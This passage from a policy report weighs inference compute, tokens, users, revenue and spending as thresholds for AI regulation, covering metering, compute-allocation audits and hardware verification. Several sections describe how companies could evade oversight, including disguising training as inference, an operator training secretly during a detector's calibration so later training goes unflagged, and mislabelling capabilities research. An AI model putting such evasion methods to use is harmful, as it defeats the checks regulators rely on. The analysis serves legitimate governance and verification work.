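User numbers are the most stable measure because they don't change if a company makes its model more efficient or lets it reason for longer. But they are a poor measure of how much customers depend on a model. If an insurer hands all its claims to AI agents, it may appear in the statistics as one API customer, although its business would stop if the model failed or the developer withdrew it. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out risks that arise because a model runs in a critical setting, such as healthcare or finance.

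Token counts would show the insurer's heavy use, but they also rise when nothing about the users has changed. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and grow faster than actual use. Google's later figures fit this argument, since its monthly tokens rose about 2.5-fold between October 2025 and May 2026, while the Gemini app took a year to grow from 650 million users to a billion. The comparison is rough because the tokens cover all of Google's products. Still, a fixed token threshold would cover more services every year, including some whose audiences weren't growing.

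FLOP have the opposite problem, because companies constantly find ways to do the same work with fewer. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month. A service that processes 30 trillion tokens a month on a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 6 × 10^24, so the law covers it. The company then switches to an equally good mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. The total falls below the threshold, to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, although the service handles the same traffic equally well. The company could then more than double its traffic before the law covered it again.

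Rewarding efficiency makes no sense in a law meant to address bias or dependence, because a more efficient model influences its users just as much. It might be welcome in a law meant to save electricity.

Revenue is the easiest of the four measures to check, since auditors already review it. It also shows which companies can afford to comply, and the American state acts use it for that purpose. But it is a poor measure of influence, because a free chatbot may reach far more people than an expensive product for lawyers.

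South Korea uses different units to set thresholds for different duties. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the duty to manage the risks of large advanced systems depends on criteria that include more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A separate rule requires foreign companies without an office in Korea to appoint a local representative if they average a million daily users there or have enough revenue. The law thus uses training compute to gauge a system's capability, and users or revenue to gauge a company's presence in the country.

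China uses user numbers to decide when a company must reassess the safety of its AI service. Under its 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, companies must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The first assessment applies to services of any size. By the time of the second, more people could be harmed, and the company has some experience of how they use the service.

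California's AI Transparency Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the state removed this threshold in September 2026, weeks after the Act took effect. An analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee gives two reasons for the change: legislators wanted to cover people who download and modify open-source systems, and marking content costs little compared with developing a model. A threshold may be unnecessary when a requirement costs little to meet.

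### Inference inside the company

The units differ most when a company uses a model for its own research. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, and each directs agents that process 100 million tokens a day. That is about 28 agents per person, if they run around the clock at the speed of the Navier–Stokes agents. With 100 billion active parameters, the agents use 10^23 FLOP a day, or 3 × 10^24 a month. This is ten times the compute of the chatbot with a billion users, but the model has only 5,000 users and brings in no direct revenue.

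Röttger and colleagues would count these employees, because their proposal includes models that companies make available only to their own staff. But 5,000 people is far below a threshold in the millions, which is sensible for bias. If the concern is AI systems designing their successors, only tokens or FLOP would show how much of this work is happening.

Even then, customer traffic could hide a rise in the company's internal use. Google's API alone handled about 46 trillion tokens a day in October 2026, while the agents in the example process half a trillion. If a company with that much outside traffic increased its internal use tenfold from half a trillion, its total would rise by only about 10 per cent, which could easily pass for ordinary growth. Companies should therefore report internal and external use separately. They could take both figures from their computing records.

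Existing laws often exclude internal use. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't apply to models used for research and development before they reach the market. An unreleased model could therefore do a great deal of research without triggering any duties under the Act. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the December 2025 draft of China's rules on human-like services also excluded companies' in-house use. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about emotional dependence on chatbots, but it would be a serious gap in a rule about automated research.

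### Open-weight models with many hosts

The developer of a closed model can calculate the model's total use by adding its own figures to those from any cloud companies that run copies on its behalf. Nobody has the total for an open-weight model. Its developer may know how many times people have downloaded it, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or a million customers.

Röttger and colleagues would place the reporting duty on whoever makes a model available to users, whether or not they developed it. Each host would send the authority a monthly file with its user numbers for each model, and the authority would add up the numbers across hosts. If 300 hosts each had 40,000 European users of the same model, the authority would find 12 million users, which no single host could have known. This only works if the reporting threshold is low. With a threshold of 100,000 users per host,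 the 300 hosts might all be exempt.

The same method would work for compute. A host can count its tokens, and the number of active parameters in an open-weight model is usually public, so anyone can convert the token count into FLOP. This is one of the few ways in which open-weight models are easier to measure than closed ones, since developers of closed models often keep the models' size secret.

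The total would leave out people who run a model only for themselves. Röttger and colleagues exclude them because they are unlikely to add up to millions and because making individuals report would be impractical. The omission matters more for compute, since one person with rented chips can run thousands of agents. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether modified versions count towards the original model. Counting each version separately could divide a very popular model into hundreds of small ones, while counting them together could make its developer responsible for biases that somebody else introduced.

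Any duty triggered by the authority's total would also have to fall on somebody who can carry it out. A developer can test an open-weight model for bias and publish a better version, but it can't make other people stop using the old one. Large hosts can replace the model, warn users and investigate complaints. Most duties that follow from wide use should therefore fall on large hosts, just as the Digital Services Act places its duties on the service.

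### Different duties for wide use

When a model is likely to have dangerous capabilities, laws impose duties such as protecting it from theft and testing whether it could help someone make weapons. Applying the same duties to a popular but harmless chatbot would cost money without protecting anyone. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compared their proposal with the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice and found that the draft's four main categories of risk all concerned advanced capabilities. They still thought most of the draft's duties were general enough to be useful, since a developer could include tests for bias in its safety report. But they warned that using reach as a criterion could burden more companies, distract from the most serious risks and require regulators to have two kinds of expertise.

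A separate set of duties for widely used services would avoid much of this. It could include regular tests for bias, independent audits, data for researchers and protection for minors. Where customers depend on a model, the duties could also include a plan for failures and reasonable notice before the company withdraws the model.

The timing would suit these duties too. Companies learn a model's total use only after release, but bias and dependence build up gradually, so a duty that starts a few months after a service becomes popular can still prevent most of the harm. The duty can also end when people stop using the service, whereas a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous even if its audience shrinks.

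The main argument against a complete separation is that reach multiplies the harm a dangerous model can do. If one user in a million wants to commit a serious crime, a service with a billion users has a thousand such people, while a laboratory with 500 researchers probably has none. Recital 110 of the AI Act also treats systemic risk as increasing with both capability and reach. But those thousand people matter only if the model can help them, which total serving volume doesn't measure. Regulators should use capability tests to find out, and could then require stronger safeguards for a dangerous model that anyone can use than for one available only to a few vetted laboratories.

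## Metering and checking inference compute

Every inference trigger requires someone to calculate the compute used and someone else to check the figure. AI companies already count tokens because they charge for them, and cloud providers count the hours customers use their chips. Converting either record into FLOP is harder than the usual formula of 2 × active parameters × tokens suggests.

### From tokens to FLOP

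The formula covers only the work that the model's parameters do on each token. A model also compares each token with all the text before it, an operation called attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller version:

- FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × width

Layers are the successive stages of the calculation, context length is the number of tokens in view, and width is how many numbers represent a token at each stage. A model with 100 billion parameters might have 83 layers and a width of 10,000. For that model, the extra term is less than 1 per cent of the first term at a context length of 1,024 tokens and equal to it at 120,000. If the model reads a 200,000-token document, it uses 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, compared with the simple estimate of 2 × 10^11. The whole document takes 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, 2.7 times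 the simple estimate.

Some newer papers, such as *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), use a 4 in the second term where Kaplan and colleagues use a 2. Both versions give the same total over a whole text, because the average token has only half of the text before it. For a token written at the end of the document, the 4 is correct, and the model uses more than four times as much compute as the simple estimate.

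A meter therefore has to account for the model's architecture. *UNREAL* (2026), a paper on processing long documents, leaves out the attention term for layers that use less compute because they don't compare every pair of tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, its count of active parameters includes the experts that a token uses, any experts that all tokens share, and the router that chooses between experts. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate its compute 18-fold.

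Caches can cause even larger errors. A cache stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a model and sends the same 100,000-token history each time. The token count is 10 million, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP by the simple formula, but with a cache the model processes the history only once, which takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Reusing the history still takes some compute, because new tokens have to be compared with the stored ones. Within a single answer the error is much smaller. In the early-stopping paper, interrupting models to ask for their provisional answers added 45 to 85 per cent to the work when measured in tokens and 43 to 83 per cent in FLOP.

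Many services also use a small draft model to speed up a large one. The draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and discards everything after the first mistake. For example, a draft model with 5 billion parameters might predict four tokens per round, with each round producing three tokens of output on average. A large model with 100 billion parameters then processes five tokens per round, the four predictions and the last token of the previous round. Together the two models use about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token of output, 1.7 times the simple estimate. The answer still arrives sooner because a chip can check several tokens almost as fast as it can generate one. None of the four providers whose products Ansari examined offers a way to account for this work.

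Low-precision arithmetic changes the speed of a calculation but not the number of operations. An Nvidia H100 chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so anyone who estimates FLOP from chip speed has to know which precision the service uses. It may use several. *MoQAE* (2025), for example, describes a way to store parts of one model's cache at different precisions. Some systems calculate with integers, and a rule about floating-point operations would miss those calculations if a court read it literally. The American state acts avoid this problem by counting integer operations too.

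### FLOP, GPU-hours and tokens

A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. At top speed, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in that time. Chips usually reach a tenth of top speed when serving a model. At that rate, the 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP estimated for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would take 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 830 H100s running for the full 88 hours. At 40 per cent of top speed, which is typical of training, about 200 H100s would be enough.

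Chips are slow at inference because they spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip has to load the cache from memory to write each token, and *KV Admission* (2025) shows that this slows the chip down more as the text grows.

With mixture-of-experts models, the relationship also depends on how busy the service is. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) explains that FLOP depend on the experts each token uses, while memory traffic depends on all the experts used by any token in a batch. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight at random. One token uses 3 per cent of the experts, and a batch of 100 tokens uses about 96 per cent. The batch requires 100 times as much arithmetic as one token but only about 31 times as much memory traffic, so a busy service gets more FLOP out of each GPU-hour than a quiet one.

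| Change to a service | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a cache | Same, unless listed separately | Fall | Fall |
| Adding a draft model | Same | Rise | Usually fall |
| Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Same | Same | Fall |
| Halving the active parameters | Same | Roughly halve | Usually fall |

FLOP are the best unit for comparing inference with training, and GPU-hours best show how a company divides up its chips. Token counts are the easiest to collect. A law could set a standard formula for converting tokens into FLOP, with a term for attention and a rule against counting cached text twice. The result could still be wrong by a factor of two, well outside the EU's 30 per cent margin for training estimates. That would be tolerable for a per-task threshold, because a chat reply and the Navier–Stokes run differ by eight orders of magnitude in compute.

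### Dean and Larsen's compute logs

The most detailed plan for recording inference inside AI companies measures it in GPU-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow the development of more capable AI by reassigning chips from research to other uses, such as serving customers. Each company would log everything its chips do so that outsiders could verify the reassignment.

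The log would separate four kinds of work: research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring for misuse. Every entry would include the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Inference entries would add the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. That last field would help with cases where a developer later trains on answers to customers, since the EU's rules leave open how to treat them.

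The company would then convert all its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems would sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable, and the company would estimate how much time its chips spent idle. It would publish each category's share of compute about every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, research on capabilities takes 64 per cent of the compute, serving customers 19 per cent and idle time 7 per cent.

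A third-party auditor would check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this job into checking that the compute the auditor can see is used as the company says, and checking that the company has no hidden compute elsewhere. GPU-hours suit the second task well because a given number of chips supplies a fixed total of GPU-hours, but not of FLOP. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours every two weeks, and its log entries and idle time should add up to that. The auditor still needs a reliable inventory of the chips, including rented ones.

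To help outsiders check the classification, each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that were not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of this compute really went to capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project, but the chance would fall to 45 per cent if the share were only 2 per cent. Someone would also have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

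Dean and Larsen don't think these steps are enough on their own, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about companies using outside compute and describing capabilities research as something else, though they note that both can happen without deliberate deception. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under this pressure. That figure is a forecast for a proposed system, so it deserves less weight than a measured error rate. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the plan.

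Even a 6 per cent error could matter under a strict limit. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute. If the error is 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allows. The same error would hardly matter for an aggregate inference trigger, because the totals of different services differ by factors of ten or more.

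The logs could also support a rule that treats serving customers as the safer use of chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a minimum share of compute for external inference, for example 70 per cent. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would enforce it. The company in Dean and Larsen's example would have to more than triple its customers' share. An aggregate trigger would have the opposite effect, because it adds duties as a company serves its customers more.

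### Checks that don't rely on the company's word

Regulators currently have to rely on companies' own figures for compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European, American and British approaches all depended on self-reporting, with no independent technical way to verify the figures.

The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but these are meant for finding faults and aren't tamper-resistant. According to estimates cited in the paper, leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

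Measuring electricity from outside the chip avoids that wait. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of GPU supply current during idle time, training and inference. A detector fitted only to idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with inference on the same hardware, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

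It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for a small experiment, but at the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The detector also has to learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault.

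The detector's main limitation for an inference trigger is that it distinguishes training from inference but doesn't measure how much inference takes place. A company that ran twice as much inference as it declared would look much the same as an honest one. The detector would be more useful for checking that chips declared as serving customers aren't training a new model.

Cryptography can establish which model produced an answer. With the method in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider commits to a specific model, then attaches to each response a mathematical proof that this model produced it. This would stop the provider from understating its FLOP by claiming to have used a smaller model. But the proofs cover only the responses they accompany, so an auditor would still have to look for work the provider left out.

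Opinions differ on how soon such tools will be usable. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the December overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready to deploy. Both views could be right if the first assumes that companies cooperate with inspectors and the second assumes that companies try to deceive them.

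### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's *Beyond Training* makes the same distinction across a much wider range of tools. It rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference on a four-point scale:

- currently deployable, if a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product
- near-term, if the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up
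- requires research and development, if important parts are missing and would take five to ten years
- speculative, if the mechanism is only an academic idea

Ansari based the ratings mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in May 2026, looked less closely at Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating where the evidence was unclear. Ansari rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. Those needing research included cryptographic proof of inference, which Ansari considered far too slow for large models. Anthropic's work is newer than this evidence.

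A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.74, but the unweighted kappa was only 0.53. Seven ratings are too few to support firm conclusions. In both disagreements, the second rater was one step more cautious than Ansari about a mechanism that Ansari counts among the fifteen. Using the second rater's ratings for those two would reduce the total to thirteen.

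Only three of the twenty mechanisms measure compute or something close to it. Two of them are deployable. Providers already count the tokens in each request, and they list cached tokens and hidden reasoning tokens separately, which helps correct the cache error. The third, measuring the energy and cost of each request, is the one speculative mechanism, because no provider in the survey reports energy use per request. Rate limits also use token counts, but to cap a customer's use. Most of the other mechanisms control access or deal with what a model says and does. They include filters that block harmful answers, records of a model's sources and permissions for agents to use tools.

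The figure of fifteen is therefore little help in judging whether a law could count inference. The two token-counting mechanisms matter much more, and they show that companies could start reporting tokens very soon. Converting those tokens to FLOP would require knowing the model's size and design, which companies could give to a regulator in confidence.

Ansari also asked how well each mechanism would work against opponents with different roles and resources. Against ordinary users with few resources, thirteen of the twenty are adequate. Against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate, because nearly all of them depend on a platform that keeps honest records and applies its own rules. This is a serious problem for an international treaty, but it matters less for a domestic law on commercial companies, which auditors can inspect and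 courts can fine.

### Who holds the records

Even a cooperative developer may not know how much inference compute its models use in total, because cloud companies run some OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own services and chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this takes up to about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with the 20 to 30 per cent that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used at the end of 2025. A law would have to specify whether the developer or the cloud company reports this use, since otherwise both or neither might count it.

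A cloud company's billing records show each customer's chip-hours, chip types and power use. They don't show the size of the customer's model or any chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere. Counting compute per task would also require records from any outside firm whose agent divides up the work.

Outsiders can roughly check a company's declared total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Epoch estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's annual power figures and the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. Such an estimate could expose a declared total far too large for a company's chips, but not a modest understatement, because nobody outside the company knows how heavily the chips were used.

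### What usage records reveal about people

Checking inference can expose what millions of people ask, whereas checking a single training run exposes a developer's secrets. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement.

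How much a regulator needs to know depends on the rule. An aggregate trigger requires only a monthly total for each model, without users' names or the text of their requests. A per-task trigger requires the total for each large job and some way to link its requests. Even without the text, such records can be sensitive, because a sudden rise in a law firm's use could hint at a merger. A law could limit this risk by having companies count the compute themselves and report only jobs above the threshold.

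Rules about the purpose of inference require much more information. Dean and Larsen's logs include code, datasets and transcripts of conversations with models, to help distinguish capabilities research from other work. The logs omit transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data, which protects those customers but leaves the auditor with less evidence about what the compute was for.

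### Models that run locally

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no usage records with any company. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports that such models are increasingly accessible and help users avoid high token costs. At 50 tokens a second, a home computer running a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 12 days to generate 50 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's hacking tests. This would use 7 × 10^17 FLOP that no meter would record, though the model would be much weaker than those AISI tested.

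Renting chips to run a larger open-weight model leaves a record, because the cloud provider bills for the hours. But the provider couldn't easily tell whether a large customer was serving a popular chatbot or working on a single task. For chips that people own, Ansari sees control of the hardware as the only fallback, but this would need secure on-chip meters, which don't exist yet.

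## Arguments against inference triggers, and the alternatives offered

Accurate measurement would make an inference trigger workable, but the trigger could still be a bad idea. The objections apply to some triggers much more than others, depending on whether the rule counts the compute customers use, the most a developer allows per task, or a model's total traffic.

### Timing and customers' choices

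The usual objection is that inference happens after release, while training-compute thresholds exist to prompt precautions before release. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of the thresholds from late 2024, makes the same objection to user numbers and other measures of a model's impact, which may arrive too late to prevent harm. Caputo adds that large pre-training runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can anticipate them and roughly predict the results.

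This objection rules out total serving volume as a way to catch dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker against a rule based on the most compute a developer allows per task, because the developer sets that limit before release. But the developer may not set it until after training, which is too late for one important precaution, protecting the model from theft during training.

Customers' use of a model also changes constantly. Ord notes that an operator can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas more pre-training makes every answer more expensive. A rule based on actual use could therefore cover a model one day and not the next.

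A rule based on the developer's limit avoids this, but the limit is a setting that the developer could easily lower before an inspection and raise afterwards, whereas a training run is hard to reverse. A law could require notice before any increase and keep a model covered for a year after its limit last exceeded the threshold.

### Harmless work, careful reasoning and monitoring

Nearly all heavy use is harmless. Suppose customers start a million jobs a month that each use more than 50 million tokens, and 100 of these are attacks. A regulator who investigated every job would find one attack per 10,000 investigations. Requiring a report or permission for each long job is therefore impractical, unless the threshold is high enough to exclude ordinary software work.

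The objection is weaker if crossing the threshold only obliges the developer to test its model, because one set of tests covers all the later harmless jobs. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger cheaper and less final duties, and testing fits that principle better than restriction. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, the Institute for Law & AI's comments to California's advisers, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest other ways for AI laws to spare harmless services. A law could exempt cheap, high-volume services that the extra cost would make unviable. It could also release a model from some duties if months of use show that it hasn't contributed to the relevant risk.

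A related worry is that an inference trigger would discourage careful reasoning. A model that checks its answers uses more tokens, so a company near the threshold could avoid the law by making its model check less. But this incentive is limited to companies near the threshold. A company already above it takes on no extra obligations when its model reasons for longer, and one far below it has no reason to cut back. The law can't simply exempt careful reasoning, because the extra steps that help a model secure a program also help it break into one.

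Compute used for monitoring is easier to exempt. Suppose an agent with 100 billion active parameters processes 10 million tokens, and a second model of the same size reads all of them to look for misuse. The monitor doubles the compute for the job from 2 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP. If the threshold were 3 × 10^18 FLOP, the law would cover the job only because the company was monitoring it.

A law could exclude monitoring from the compute it counts, as the European Commission excludes purely diagnostic evaluations from training compute. The exemption would have to be limited to monitors that can only stop the job or alert a person, because a second model that corrects the agent or picks its best answer also makes the system more capable.

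### Cost and the existing filter

High prices already limit how much people use long reasoning. Ord sees a possible benefit in this, because if the first AI systems with human-level ability cost more to run than human workers, policymakers and safety researchers could study them before they transform the economy. High prices reduce the risk of sudden mass use for now, but they are falling quickly. They also do little to stop someone from running a few dangerous tasks when a hacking attempt costs about $10.

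Better evidence supports the argument that the existing filter already catches the most capable systems. Arnold and Bernardo wrote in 2025 that more training compute tends to mean better performance at any fixed amount of inference, and Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 data support this. The filter will also catch more models each year. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

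But McCandlish's disclosure that some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP weakens this argument, at least for the American threshold. Catching the largest models also isn't enough if a smaller one is dangerous. Regulators may learn of the danger from a large model with the same hacking skill, but that doesn't oblige anyone to test or protect the smaller one.

### Moving compute back into training

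An inference trigger would give developers a reason to spend compute before release instead. Ord describes how a developer could do this by giving a model extra inference compute to improve its answers, training a new model to give equally good answers without the extra compute, and repeating the cycle.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 such rounds in 40 days. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, a professional's level, when it didn't. A gap that size means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Training had therefore captured enough of the benefit of search to produce a very strong player, but far from all of it. Ord noted in 2025 that no developer had visibly succeeded with this method for language models.

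The shift would help regulators in one way, because the EU's threshold counts inference that produces private training data. But Ord warns that the shift could also let companies make their best models much more capable without outsiders knowing, since the threshold leads to oversight only when a model reaches the market.

Developers already have a strong commercial reason to move compute into training, because a model that needs fewer tokens is cheaper to serve. An inference trigger would probably add little to that incentive. This objection therefore supports keeping a training-compute threshold alongside any inference trigger, but it is a weak reason to reject the trigger.

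### Inference compute against the criteria for training compute

Heim and Koessler used six criteria to argue for training compute. The table applies them to the two most plausible inference measures.

| Criterion | Training compute | Highest compute allowed per task | Total serving volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Fairly well, but less than it used to | Well for hacking and other checkable work, poorly for much else | Tracks reach, not ability |
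| Easy to measure | Yes | Yes for one request, harder for a whole job | Tokens easily, FLOP roughly |
| Hard to get around | Yes, because cutting it weakens the model | No, because customers can split jobs | Fairly, though greater efficiency lowers it |
| Known before release | Yes | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | No |
| Outsiders can check it | In principle | Partly, by using the product | Roughly, from a company's chips |
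| Rises with a company's resources | Yes | No | Usually |

The per-task limit does well on timing, but badly on circumvention and cost. A two-person firm can rent a model and run it for days, so a rule based on this limit alone could burden companies that the training threshold deliberately spares. Arnold and Bernardo also ask whether a measure is clear and stays accurate over time. A token limit is clear, but what counts as a long task changes every year. Inference compute is therefore a poor first filter, but it is more useful for deciding which models just below a training threshold deserve a closer look.

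### Hooker's critique

Critics pointed out the problem inference poses for compute thresholds before reasoning models were on sale. Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The essay came out in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1.

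One of Hooker's main arguments was that training compute does not reflect improvements that come after training, such as taking the best of many answers, reasoning in writing, looking up documents and reading longer texts. Hooker cited research on such methods, which Heim and Koessler describe as equivalent to up to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Small models were also improving fast. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59 per cent to 77.15 per cent in about two years.

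The essay also raised problems that a better count of inference wouldn't solve. Two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training, and a product can combine several models that are each below the threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, warned that developers might concentrate on staying below the threshold instead of reducing risk.

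Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's critique raised relevant challenges but "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. If a threshold is only a filter, the tests that follow can distinguish a model with safety training from one without it. This doesn't answer Hooker's point about inference, because a model below the threshold may never undergo those tests. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited Hooker's argument as a problem that current thresholds hadn't solved.

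Instead of counting inference compute, Hooker recommends ranking each year's models on an index of several measures and auditing the top 5 to 10 per cent. The cut-off would then adjust automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income.

One problem with a percentile threshold is that it covers more models as more enter the ranking. The top 5 to 10 per cent is 10 to 20 models if 200 are ranked, but 100 to 200 if 2,000 are. A developer also can't know before training where its model will rank. And benchmark scores depend on how many tokens each model may use, so the index would need a standard inference budget.

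### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that inference compute was contributing about as much to leading models' capabilities as training compute. They would therefore base coverage mainly on the company rather than on any model's compute.

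Their sample trigger applies to research and development on general AI models meant to reason about as well as a typical person or better. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration, and say a legislature could instead count spending on compute alone or combine the two.

Serving customers isn't research, so a popular chatbot wouldn't bring its maker under the law. Inference by research agents should count, but it would add little to the total. The 5,000 employees in the earlier example, whose agents use 3 × 10^24 FLOP a month, would add about $25 million a year at Heim and Koessler's training prices. The real cost might be $100 million, because chips run less efficiently during inference, but that is still a tenth of the trigger.

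One reason for regulating companies is that training compute keeps getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If models learn continuously after release, all the compute used to run them might count as training compute. It is also unclear whether, if a covered model produces a more efficient design, a new model with that design should be covered even though its own training is below the threshold. With a spending trigger, the answers to these questions don't affect whether the law applies.

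Some risks also don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's security. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A company might have a highly capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two might be dangerous only in combination.

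Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug maker, by contrast, rarely does anything that makes a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks suits hosted reasoning models particularly well, because a developer can change at any time how long the models reason.

It also lets the law avoid defining a "new model". The law could instead require covered companies to report at regular intervals on all their systems, and to disclose separately any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. A company that raised its token limit tenfold might have to disclose this even if the model was small and had no further training.

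One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already treat related companies as one when necessary. So few companies spend this much on AI that an attempt to hide would be easy to notice. This answer is convincing, and the American state acts already count affiliates' revenue together.

Their answer is weaker for dangerous models from small companies. They accept that regulating large developers would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. Inference worsens this problem because a small company can start from someone else's model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the fine-tuning that taught the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length would cost about $240 in chip time, not counting the cost of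 the examples.

The advisers Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 preferred thresholds based on training compute. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) says they cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because these could miss "key players". Research spending is a better guide than staff numbers, since a small team can spend a lot on chips. But a spending threshold would still miss an outside firm that builds a powerful agent cheaply on a rented model.

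Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider combining a compute threshold with a spending test. The effect of such a combination depends on whether a company must meet both conditions or just one. The main duties in the state acts, and all those in Anthropic's framework, apply only to companies that meet both a compute condition and a size condition. This spares small companies, but it can't fill the gap that inference creates. A law that covered companies meeting either condition would reach a big developer that relied on smaller reasoning models, but not a small developer doing the same.

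Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is also considering supervision of whole companies through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Such a body could revise a rule on token budgets without waiting for a legislature, but the industry might gain too much influence over it. The body would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

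### Testing models with generous inference budgets

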